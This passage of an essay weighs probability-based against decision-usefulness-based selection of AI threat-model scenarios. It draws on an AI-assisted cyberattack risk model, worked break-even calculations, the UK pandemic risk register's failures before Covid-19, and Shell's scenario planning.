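# Should AI threat models be judged by probability or by decision usefulness?

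## What a threat model is and two ways to judge one

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, the steps and capabilities involved, and how bad the harm would be. The practice began in computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of a system, a host or a piece of data. Companies that build the most capable AI models now also write threat models to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards to build.

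No company or government can prepare for every way AI might cause a catastrophe, so each has to pick some scenarios to plan for. People disagree about how to pick. On the probability-first view, planners should choose scenarios by how likely or plausible they are. On the usefulness-first view, they should choose the scenarios whose study would most improve their decisions, even if the chance of the event is small or unknown. The disagreement is older than AI and also arises in national risk registers, oil companies' scenario work and water planning.

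### One misuse case, from actor to harm

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how analysts build a threat model. They typically start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They then write out who the attacker is, which weakness they exploit, which techniques they use at each stage, and what damage follows. They also state their assumptions about the attacker's tools, skills and resources. Finally, they look for bottlenecks, the steps where most attackers fail today and where help from an AI model would matter most, because safeguards do the most good there.

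*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a case of this kind. A cybercrime group sends carefully targeted phishing emails to a large US company in the S&P 500 and gets into its systems. The group installs malware, moves from machine to machine and gains administrator's rights. Then it steals data or money, or demands a ransom.

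The researchers, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, split this story into six parts: how many groups would try it, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that the phishing works, the chance that the malware works if the phishing does, the chance that the group then reaches its goal, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the six gives the expected damage per year.

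Their study estimated probabilities for the malware step alone. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then looked at tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and estimated the chance of success for a group whose AI model could solve each one. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed considerably, so the figures are more useful as a demonstration than as a measurement.

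Invented figures for the other five parts show the effect of such a change. Suppose 10 groups each make 5 attempts a year, phishing works 40% of the time, the last step works 50% of the time, and each success costs the victim $10 million. If the malware step works 25% of the time, the expected total is 2.5 successes and $25 million in damage a year. If it works 35% of the time, expected damage rises by 40%, to $35 million.

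The general account, in which criminals use language models to break into large firms, is the threat model. The story of one group and one firm is a scenario, a description of one way events could unfold. Planners can use a scenario without necessarily predicting that it will happen. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) compared existing definitions of the word and found that most describe a possible and plausible story about the future, shaped by outside forces.

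People also use the term "threat model" in different ways. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, keep it for cases with an adversary who intends harm, but note that some authors also include threats without an adversary. The wider sense suits AI better because an AI system might do damage that no human intended.

### Possible, plausible and probable

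A scenario is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if a credible causal path leads from its start to the harm, though this doesn't establish exactly how likely it is. Its probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely it is to happen within a stated period. The phishing case is plainly possible, and it is plausible because criminals already carry out every step. We can give it a probability only once we specify the event and the dates, for instance at least one such theft from an S&P 500 company during 2027.

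Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that professional futurists use these words interchangeably. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) counts a scenario as sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". AI developers use the same idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists "a credible pathway to extreme harm" among the features that make a risk suitable for a company's safety policy to cover. British officials combine plausibility with likelihood when they plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

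Advocates of scenario planning often prefer plausibility because they expect it to free people from the influence of past frequencies. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. They showed 264 people diagrams of the forces behind UK house prices and Covid-19 deaths, and asked for a high and a low future value. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones. With the simpler diagram for house prices, the average gap between high and low was about £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". With the more complex diagram, the gaps were £85,000, £83,000 and £213,000.

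Taken together, the house-price answers showed a small difference between "plausible" and "probable", while the Covid-19 answers showed no detectable difference. "Surprising" produced a wider range of answers in both cases. A committee that asks for plausible scenarios may well get the probable ones, although the participants were online volunteers with degrees and no particular expertise, and professional planners might do better.

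### Why a detailed story convinces

Adding detail to a scenario can also make it more plausible but less probable. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the previous steps have happened. Each step looks likely, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Adding another detail can't raise that figure, because the scenario with the detail is a special case of the scenario without it.

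Readers tend to feel the reverse. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this error the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about disasters in the coming year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, even though the first event includes every case of the second.

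Professionals did no better when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them working analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group judged the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and gave 0.14%. Another group judged the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave 0.47%. The invasion made the break easier to believe because it supplied a cause.

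The effect also appears when people place bets, so a misreading of the word "probability" does not explain it away. In another test the researchers offered students $25 if a chosen run of colours turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of those who played for real money, 65% bet on a run that contained a shorter run also on offer, even though the longer run could never be the better bet. The wording of a question does affect the error rate. When students estimated the percentage of men who had had heart attacks, and the percentage who had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% made the error. When they counted men out of 100 instead, 25% did. Tversky and Kahneman point out that they designed their problems to provoke the mistake, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work.

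They also warn that people overestimate the probability of an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, and underestimate the probability of one that can happen in many separate unlikely ways. If ten independent routes lead to the same harm and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%, compared with 11% for the ten-step story. A planner who dismisses every route as too unlikely misjudges the harm, as does one who guards against only the best-described route.

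Detail can make a prediction more useful. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be worth more than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider forecast is more likely to prove right. Similarly, "Criminals will misuse AI" is nearly certain but does not help a defender decide what to build. The six-part phishing story is far less likely to come true as written, but it includes steps where a defender can put a barrier.

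### The case for each view

Touzet and colleagues make the best case for estimating probabilities. They argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. A company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, needs a common scale to compare the risk of a cyberattack with that of a biological attack and weigh both against the benefits of release. Estimates for each step of a scenario also show where AI changes a risk most, and people can check them against new incidents and experiments. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have become far safer, which Touzet and colleagues attribute partly to risk modelling. The conjunction fallacy strengthens their case, since a planner who never multiplies the probabilities of the steps has no check against mistaking a good story for a likely one.

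Touzet and colleagues treat a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and severity, so an unlikely disaster can outrank a likely nuisance. They also warn that people give numbers too much weight because numbers look precise. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk from nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack and advised against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They expected that publishing the figures would let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

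*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, is the fullest recent statement of the usefulness-first view. It discusses AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, and compares preparing for it to defence planning. Military planners prepare a response to a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely one is. They pick scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", especially those nobody has prepared for.

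Sarma and colleagues' stronger argument is that knowing an event has a 20% chance gives a decision-maker little information about whether any particular action would change that chance. A decision-maker needs to know what difference the action makes, and a ranking of scenarios by likelihood leaves that out. Sarma and colleagues also hold that preparing for hard cases often produces tools that are useful in easier ones.

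Both camps require plausibility and consider severity, so they agree on more than their slogans suggest. They disagree about whether a scenario's place in the plan should depend on what anyone can do about it. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) found a similar false choice in the scenario field, where rival schools had built their identities on either plausibility or probability, and urged planners to combine the two.

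### Choosing, spending and timing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. Someone who calls a scenario too unlikely to plan for may mean that nobody should study it, that nobody should spend much on it, or that nobody needs to act on it yet. These claims need different evidence.

Choosing scenarios takes a workshop and a few weeks of analysis, which cost little compared with a security programme. A scenario can therefore be included if it has a credible path to a serious harm and if analysing it might change some decision. Even modellers who estimate probabilities choose their scenarios first. Murray, Quarks and colleagues settled their nine cyber scenarios over several rounds with four security experts, aiming for a representative spread of attacks, and only then began to estimate how likely each was to succeed.

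Probability is useful for deciding how much to spend on each scenario. The planner must compare the cost of a measure with the loss it would prevent, which requires at least a rough estimate of how likely that loss is.

Deciding when to act requires a warning sign that people can observe and a judgement about how long the measure takes to put in place. Sarma and colleagues propose concrete triggers. If AI systems did more than half of AI research, for example, planners would have to revise any assumption that very capable AI is far off. Several developers similarly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. Waiting for a trigger makes sense only if the warning comes early enough to put the measure in place. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government that waited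 for mass job losses would be too late to cushion them.

### A worked example

Two invented scenarios show how the two views can lead to different judgements. Scenario A has a 20% chance of happening over the planning period and would cause a loss of £100 million. Scenario B has a 1% chance and would cause a loss of £2 billion. For each scenario, a measure costing £5 million is available. The measure against A would avert 10% of the loss, perhaps because the harm has many causes and the measure deals with only one. The measure against B would avert 90%.

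| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 1% |
| Loss if it happens | 100 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of the measure | 5 | 5 |
| Share of the loss averted | 10% | 90% |
| Expected saving | 2 | 18 |
| Net benefit | −3 | +13 |
| Break-even probability | 50% | about 0.28% |

The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is 20 in both cases. A planner who ranks by probability alone puts A far ahead, while one who ranks by expected loss sees a tie. But each measure costs 5, and the one against A saves 2 on average while the one against B saves 18. Neither ranking takes into account how much the measures save.

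The break-even probability is the chance above which a precaution is worth its cost. It equals the cost divided by the loss that the precaution would avert if the event happened. For B that is 5 divided by 1,800, or about 0.28%. The planner only needs to know whether B's true probability is above that figure, so the decision is the same at 0.7%, 1% or 3%. The estimate of 1% could be three times too high without changing the decision. For A the break-even probability is 50%, so the precaution would be worth its cost only if the true probability were more than two and a half times the estimate of 20%.

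The same arithmetic shows how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose B's probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and a study could determine which. Without the study, the planner uses the average, 1%, buys the measure and expects to gain 13. With the study, if the probability is 1.9%, the planner buys the measure, which saves 34.2 and costs 5, for a gain of 29.2. If it is 0.1%, the measure would save only 1.8, so the planner doesn't buy it and gains nothing. The expected gain with the study is the average of 29.2 and 0, which is 14.6. That is 1.6 more than without the study, so the planner should pay at most 1.6 for it. Decision theorists call this figure the value of information.

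Researching a probability is useful only if the result could change what someone does. If the two candidate probabilities were 0.5% and 1.5%, the study would have no value, because both are above 0.28% and the planner would buy the measure either way.

A usefulness-first planner still has to consider probability. If B's true chance is 0.1%, the measure against it costs 5 and saves only 1.8. One such purchase does little harm, but a thousand of them, each against a different frightening scenario, would cost 5,000 to save 1,800. The estimate that the measure averts 90% of the loss needs as much scrutiny as the 1% probability. If the measure averted only a fifth of the loss, the break-even probability would rise to 1.25%, and the measure would no longer be worth buying.

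Exaggerating the loss distorts the reasoning in a similar way. If B were a thousand times worse, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.00028%, which is so small that nobody could show the real probability is lower. Sarma and colleagues see this danger in a common argument for preparing early, that too little preparation does more harm than too much. Taken to extremes, they write, it can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. The harms of preparing too much, such as research that never happens or rules that only large firms can afford to follow, are spread out and hard to count. They therefore prefer measures that help in many scenarios at once, and the example supports this. At 0.1%, the measure against B isn't worth its cost, but if it worked equally well against five separate scenarios of that size and likelihood, it would save 9 and cost 5.

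### When experts cannot agree on the number

The example assumed that somebody could supply a probability, or at least two candidates with equal odds. For many AI scenarios, nobody can do this in a way that others accept. Analysts call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on the economics of climate change, describes it as a situation where no particular probability distribution fits across models, scenarios or parameter values. *WhatIf* (2026), on computer simulation for policy-makers, also includes cases where people cannot reliably specify the threats, the causes or even the relevant variables in advance.

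Researchers disagree over models in climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 model structures from published work, with no strong consensus on how likely each component was to be right. It then ranked policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

Forecasts of advanced AI are at least as unsettled. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions sound similar. Even under a single definition, changing how the question was framed moved estimates by 10 to 15 years. Clearer terms would not remove all of the disagreement, because people with similar training,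 in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Break-even reasoning helps with part of this. If one expert puts scenario B at 0.5% and another at 10%, their estimates differ by a factor of 20, but both are above the break-even probability, so both experts should still buy the measure. If their estimates are 0.01% and 5%, the break-even probability lies between them, and the method cannot determine whether to buy. The planner can then pay for a study that might narrow the gap, look for a cheaper measure that is worth buying even at the lower estimate, or compare plans by their regret. Where the uncertainty is as deep as *WhatIf* describes, the size of the loss and the effect of the measure are also uncertain, so the planner has no firm break-even probability to compare an estimate with.

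## Pandemic influenza in the UK risk register before Covid-19

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the British government described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk facing the country. Officials had estimated how many people would fall ill, how many would die and how many workers would stay at home. The pandemic that arrived in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus, and Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. One of her main criticisms is that planners relied too much on a single scenario and on how likely it was. This seems to count against the probability-first view, but the planning documents suggest a somewhat different fault.

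### How the register works

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the rules of the current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). For each risk, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario and gives it two scores, which panels of experts from inside and outside government review.

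The likelihood score puts the chance of the scenario in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. The impact score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The two scores place each risk on a five-by-five matrix. The register covers sudden events, while the government separately assesses slow pressures such as climate change and the evolving impact of AI.

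The register gives the likelihood of malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over the next two years, because these threats change quickly. For non-malicious risks, such as floods and pandemics, the period is five years, up from two in earlier editions, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. Two risks in the same likelihood band can therefore have different annual probabilities. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while 5% over five years is about 1% a year.

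The likelihood also applies only to the scenario described, not to the whole class of events. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) modelled its influenza scenario on the 1918 pandemic and noted that the likelihood of a milder pandemic was higher than the figure it gave.

Officials use the scenarios to work out what the country needs. Hammond described the process to the inquiry in *Witness Statement of Katharine Hammond* (2023). She ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessment, from 2016 to 2020. Her staff compared the scenarios and took the highest figure for each kind of consequence, such as the number of hospital beds or mortuary places needed. These figures, called the planning assumptions, went to local councils, emergency services and the NHS.

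In 2019 the UK's planning assumption for excess deaths over a sustained period was 820,000, based on the influenza scenario. The next highest figure was up to 3,000, for cold weather. The influenza scenario alone therefore determined how many excess deaths the whole country had to plan for.

### How influenza came to stand for every pandemic

Before Covid-19 the assessment had only two scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new or newly recognised infection other than influenza. Hallett compares them across three editions.

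| Edition | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million (50%) | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million (50%) | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 edition of the assessment, the influenza scenario has 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for other emerging infectious diseases, and no scenario falls between the two. The assessment could therefore include a new virus that was not influenza only as a small outbreak.

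The low figures came from a 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, that health services had contained. In February 2013 an expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, told the Department of Health that another emerging respiratory infection was "likely" and "probable", but that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Although the committee had described something close to deep uncertainty, the department based its scenario on SARS alone, a decision Hallett calls a significant error.

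The assessment's rules for admitting risks also made it harder to include a second pandemic scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released the 2019 method, which describes the assessment as "pragmatically selective". A non-malicious risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. It also had to represent other risks of its type and be severe enough to challenge central government. Officials could leave a risk out if its impact resembled that of another, more likely risk.

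This last rule saves work and is sensible for many emergencies. A council that has planned to house people after a flood doesn't need a separate plan for housing them after a burst reservoir. But the rule is based on the damage each risk does. A coronavirus pandemic could fill the same hospitals and mortuaries as an influenza pandemic, so it would look like a duplicate even if stopping it required very different equipment and staff. The rule therefore favoured keeping only the likelier of the two, whether or not anyone applied it to a coronavirus.

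The matrix then directed effort towards influenza. Under the 2019 method, risks in the red area of the matrix probably needed their own plans, while generic planning would be enough for risks of limited or moderate impact. Influenza scored 5 for impact, and the emerging disease scored 3 (moderate) and was rated amber overall.

UK assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but received only two interim plans, which health agencies had written for narrower purposes. One was a 2003 plan for SARS, and the other was a 2014 plan for MERS, another coronavirus disease. She was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

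The Scottish and Welsh governments also used the single scenario. Scottish officials wrote their own assessment in 2018 by replacing the UK's population figures with Scotland's. Wales relied on the UK assessment directly.

In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, warned that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office acknowledged a related weakness, that choosing one scenario to represent a group can "mask cumulative risk". It gave the example that foot and mouth disease may be unlikely while an outbreak of some exotic animal disease is much more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described the same error, in which people underestimate the probability of an outcome that can happen in many separate ways. The problem applies equally to human diseases.

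### Why the plans left out prevention

The influenza scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill and did not account for any government response. The 2014, 2016 and 2019 editions of the assessment explained that the effect of countermeasures was hard to predict because it would depend on the virus.

An estimate of the harm without countermeasures is a useful baseline, but planners had no estimate of how much of that harm a countermeasure would prevent, which a break-even calculation needs. If a system for testing people and tracing their contacts prevented 5% of the 820,000 deaths, for example, it would save 41,000 lives in a pandemic of that severity. The 5% is invented, and a real estimate would have been very uncertain. Without one, planners could compare ways of coping with the deaths but not ways of preventing them.

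The scenario for emerging diseases was based on the opposite assumption, that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control, which is partly why the outbreak stayed small. The 2019 assessment therefore lists different capabilities for the two risks. Those for an emerging disease include public health staff to trace contacts, protective equipment, isolation units and quarantine facilities. Those for influenza include stockpiles of medical countermeasures, extra health and social care, plans for managing the dead, and messages encouraging hygiene and social distancing, but not contact tracing.

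So contact tracing appeared only in the scenario with 2,000 cases, not in the one with 32.8 million. Neither entry gave a reason to build a tracing system that could expand nationwide.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that it had been a failure of "doctrine" to assume that nothing could reduce the spread. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He accepted that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to plan for when everything else fails. Whitty seems right, since a government can plan for both mortuaries and contact tracing. Hammond reports that the work on excess deaths was the basis for the temporary mortuaries used in 2020.

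Scientists had raised the problem years before. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that the assessment guided emergency response fairly well but was inconsistent in guiding prevention. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". In March 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment said that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but recorded in its minutes that this should not make the document less agile.

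Because the assessments left out countermeasures, they also left out the harm those measures could do. In April 2022 a new government board on pandemic preparedness noted that the assessments still contained no full risk assessment of lockdowns and similar measures. Lockdown accounted for part of the 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Officials who had never considered using it had no reason to ask how it would affect schools, jobs or public borrowing.

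### The Academy's advice and the problem of capacity

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the assessment's method. This was the first outside review the assessment had received. According to the Academy's *NSRA Methodology Review*, officials asked what alternatives to the reasonable worst case existed and what they would add. They also asked whether each risk should have one scenario, several, or a more generic one, and whether to present each scenario both before and after mitigation.

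In its report that September, the Academy advised that "likelihood should not be the main driver for prioritisation", because officials cannot assess it with much confidence across all risks. It recommended basing decisions instead on impact and preparedness, meaning what the country can do to prevent, reduce, respond to and recover from an emergency.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's main alternative to the single worst case was a range of scenarios for each risk, to explore uncertainty and find out what additional planning each scenario would require. *Building resilience*, its public report on the lessons of the review, describes ways to build such a range. Planners can ask decision-makers which outcome they would most regret, and concentrate on that. They can use "red teams", groups whose job is to challenge a plan. They can also look for "least-regrets" choices, which turn out tolerably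 across many futures.

One of the report's examples is a set of four scenarios of energy supply and demand up to 2050, published by the company that then operated Britain's electricity system. The scenarios differed in how quickly the country cut carbon emissions and how much society changed. Planners used them to find network investments that they would be unlikely to regret, which didn't require any of the four to be the most likely.

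The review produced thirteen recommendations. According to CIR Magazine's *Engineering techniques can help risk owners build organisational resilience*, the Academy intended the government to adopt twelve of them immediately, and the last was for a more radical redesign from a "blank page".

Hallett agreed that likelihood should carry less weight, as did Walport and his successor, Sir Patrick Vallance. The former minister Sir Oliver Letwin argued to the inquiry that a very unlikely event with huge effects still has huge effects if it happens. Hallett's third recommendation is that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases. They should assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider prevention as well as consequences, and take account of what the country is able to do.

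She argues that officials should identify a risk, build the capabilities to meet it, and recalculate the risk in light of the capabilities they have. A country that can test, trace and isolate on a large scale faces a smaller pandemic risk than one that can't, even if new viruses emerge equally often.

Hammond accepted that the secretariat would have been better prepared with a scenario closer to Covid-19, and that several scenarios "may well have helped". But she did not think her staff realistically had the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic, so they used the scenario that reflected the scientific consensus in the UK and abroad. She argued that nobody can plan for everything, so the UK relied on identifying general capabilities and adapting them quickly.

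Her account of the secretariat's workload supports this. An exercise in 2016 had exposed gaps in the plans for influenza, and a programme to close them was still unfinished in January 2019. The secretariat then paused most of its projects to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. It continued only a few, including the draft pandemic legislation and the work on excess deaths. Descriptions of four more pandemics would not have helped much when the planning for influenza was still unfinished.

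The influenza planning was useful too. Hammond points out that it anticipated many effects of Covid-19 and that absence from work stayed below 25% in most sectors. About 15,000 civil servants had trained in crisis management for a no-deal exit, and some later worked on the pandemic. General capabilities did transfer from one emergency to another, as we would expect from her argument.

However, preparations for influenza transferred best to Covid-19 where the two emergencies had similar consequences. Hammond names two main differences between the influenza scenario and Covid-19. The UK had stockpiled influenza treatments that doctors knew were effective, and Covid-19 spread somewhat faster, sometimes from people without symptoms. She writes that planners might have concentrated more on developing therapies quickly if they had assumed that no treatment existed, and might have considered lockdowns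 and their economic effects if they had assumed faster or symptomless spread.

Those two changes would have required one additional scenario. A second influenza scenario with 600,000 deaths would have created plenty of work but changed the plans very little. A scenario with no available treatment and symptomless spread would have changed what officials needed to buy, whom to train and which departments to involve. The limit on capacity is a good reason to choose scenarios by what they would add to the list of capabilities, but a weaker reason to have only one scenario.

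### Likelihood, or the wrong kind of usefulness?

Officials may have given likelihood too much weight, estimated it wrongly, or chosen a scenario that did not reflect the capabilities the country would need.

Likelihood had some influence. Hammond describes the influenza scenario as the one "judged to be most likely", and the admission rules gave priority to the more likely of two similar risks. But considering likelihood did not cause the government to neglect pandemics. In 2018 officials told the incoming health secretary that an influenza pandemic was the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance in any given year, based on three in the twentieth century. It ranked first despite this low probability because its impact was so large, which is how a method that combines likelihood with severity should work.

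Underestimating the probability of a coronavirus pandemic does not explain much of its exclusion either. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk. If officials had thought a coronavirus pandemic only a tenth as likely as an influenza pandemic, at 0.3% a year, its probability would still have been 300 times the 2019 threshold for inclusion. Over five years it comes to about 1.5%, in the middle band of the current scale. Officials would have had to underestimate the probability by a factor of several hundred for that error alone to exclude the scenario.

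The assessment gave a likelihood for a 1918-style influenza pandemic and another for a SARS-sized outbreak. It did not define a pandemic caused by a new virus other than influenza, so it gave no probability for one that could have been wrong. Hallett concluded that SARS and MERS had already shown that another coronavirus outbreak was possible and that one of pandemic scale was foreseeable. She therefore rejected some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to foresee.

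The third diagnosis fits the evidence best. Influenza was a good representative of the *consequences* of pandemics, which is what officials asked about, but not of the *measures* that could prevent or limit a pandemic, which they also needed to ask about. This was a mistake about usefulness more than about probability. Officials were already trying to choose scenarios that would be useful for planning, but mostly for planning how to cope with damage.

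The missing scenario is easy to name now that everyone knows which virus came, and Hammond says only that a different scenario "might" have changed the plans. Officials could also have added a coronavirus scenario and then neglected it, as they neglected parts of the influenza programme. Still, anyone who compared the two lists of capabilities beforehand could have seen, without forecasting Covid-19, that the country's plan for tracing contacts stopped at an outbreak of 2,000 cases.

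The case does not support ignoring likelihood either. *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, by Blagden (2018), found nine limitations in the British approach but still endorsed weighing severity against likelihood as a valuable rule of thumb. A government that looked only at impact would have no way to choose between an influenza pandemic and an asteroid strike, and the Academy asked only for less focus on likelihood. In this case, likelihood was good enough to establish that pandemics deserved a great deal of money and attention, but it was a poor guide to which pandemics the plans should describe.

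### What the government has changed

The Cabinet Office (2023) described the overhaul that followed as the most substantial review since the assessment began. The 2022 edition, parts of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released, replaced the influenza scenario with a general pandemic scenario with no assumed route of transmission. It listed a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection as variations. The required capabilities now included "scalable contact tracing", the rapid development of medicines, and plans for the effects on society, education and the economy.

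The projected death toll hardly changed. In the new scenario, half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died, for about 840,000 deaths. The 2019 influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths among 32.8 million cases, which is also 2.5%. The two editions differ almost entirely in how they describe the disease and what they list to prepare, which is where the earlier edition was at fault. The scenario was still unmitigated, but the separate entry for emerging diseases now stated that failure to contain an outbreak could lead to a pandemic.

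The Cabinet Office gave likelihood some weight again in the 2023 public register. It based the worst case on assumptions about a respiratory disease because experts considered this the most likely cause of the next pandemic, judging by those since 1900. The government said it was also preparing for diseases spread through blood or sex, touch, food and water, or carriers such as mosquitoes. In a later pandemic strategy, it also treats these routes as central to deciding which capabilities to build. That is closer to what Hallett wanted, since each route calls for different measures.

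The 2026 guide prioritises "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. It rates the impact as catastrophic and the likelihood as 5–25% over five years. The old estimate of 3% a year is equivalent to about 14% over five years, which is well within that range, but it covered influenza pandemics of any severity.

Other officials give a higher figure. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025) examines threats to health over the next five years in more detail than the register. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reported that the assessment puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%. The two assessments may describe pandemics of different severity. Even if they disagree, the higher figure would move the pandemic up one band,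 and it is hard to name a capability worth having at 30% but not at 14%.

The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Its matrix has separate entries for coastal, river and surface water flooding, but only one for a pandemic and one for a smaller outbreak of an emerging disease. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to Covid Inquiry module* welcomed the move towards a wider range of scenarios. For pandemics, though, the main change has been to make the one large scenario more general.

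A general scenario no longer directs everyone towards influenza, but it also gives planners fewer details. An employer can estimate absences from the assumption that half the population will fall ill, but a health official can't use it to decide whether to invest in ventilation, clean water or mosquito control. Those decisions depend on the plans for each transmission route, and on whether officials have the time and money to complete those plans.

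## Shell's oil scenarios and the climate emission scenarios

The Royal Academy of Engineering wanted British planners to rely less on likelihood. Two well-known sets of scenarios went further and gave no probabilities. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote stories about the future of the oil market, and business schools still teach their method. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Shell's planners could explain their scenarios to managers in person, but the IPCC couldn't do that for most of its readers, who were spread around the world.

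### How Shell built its scenarios

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed the oil business would keep growing. Shell's longer-term studies soon suggested otherwise, and the company turned to scenario planning, in which planners write several accounts of the future and managers test their strategies against each. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who led the work, had come across the technique through the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. According to Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, American planners tended to estimate how likely each scenario was, while Newland and Wack asked only that it be plausible. At first Wack would consider any scenario that logic could not rule out, but this produced too many to use.

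Shell had reason to distrust its forecasts. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, recalls a probabilistic forecast from January 1971 that did not allow for an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975.

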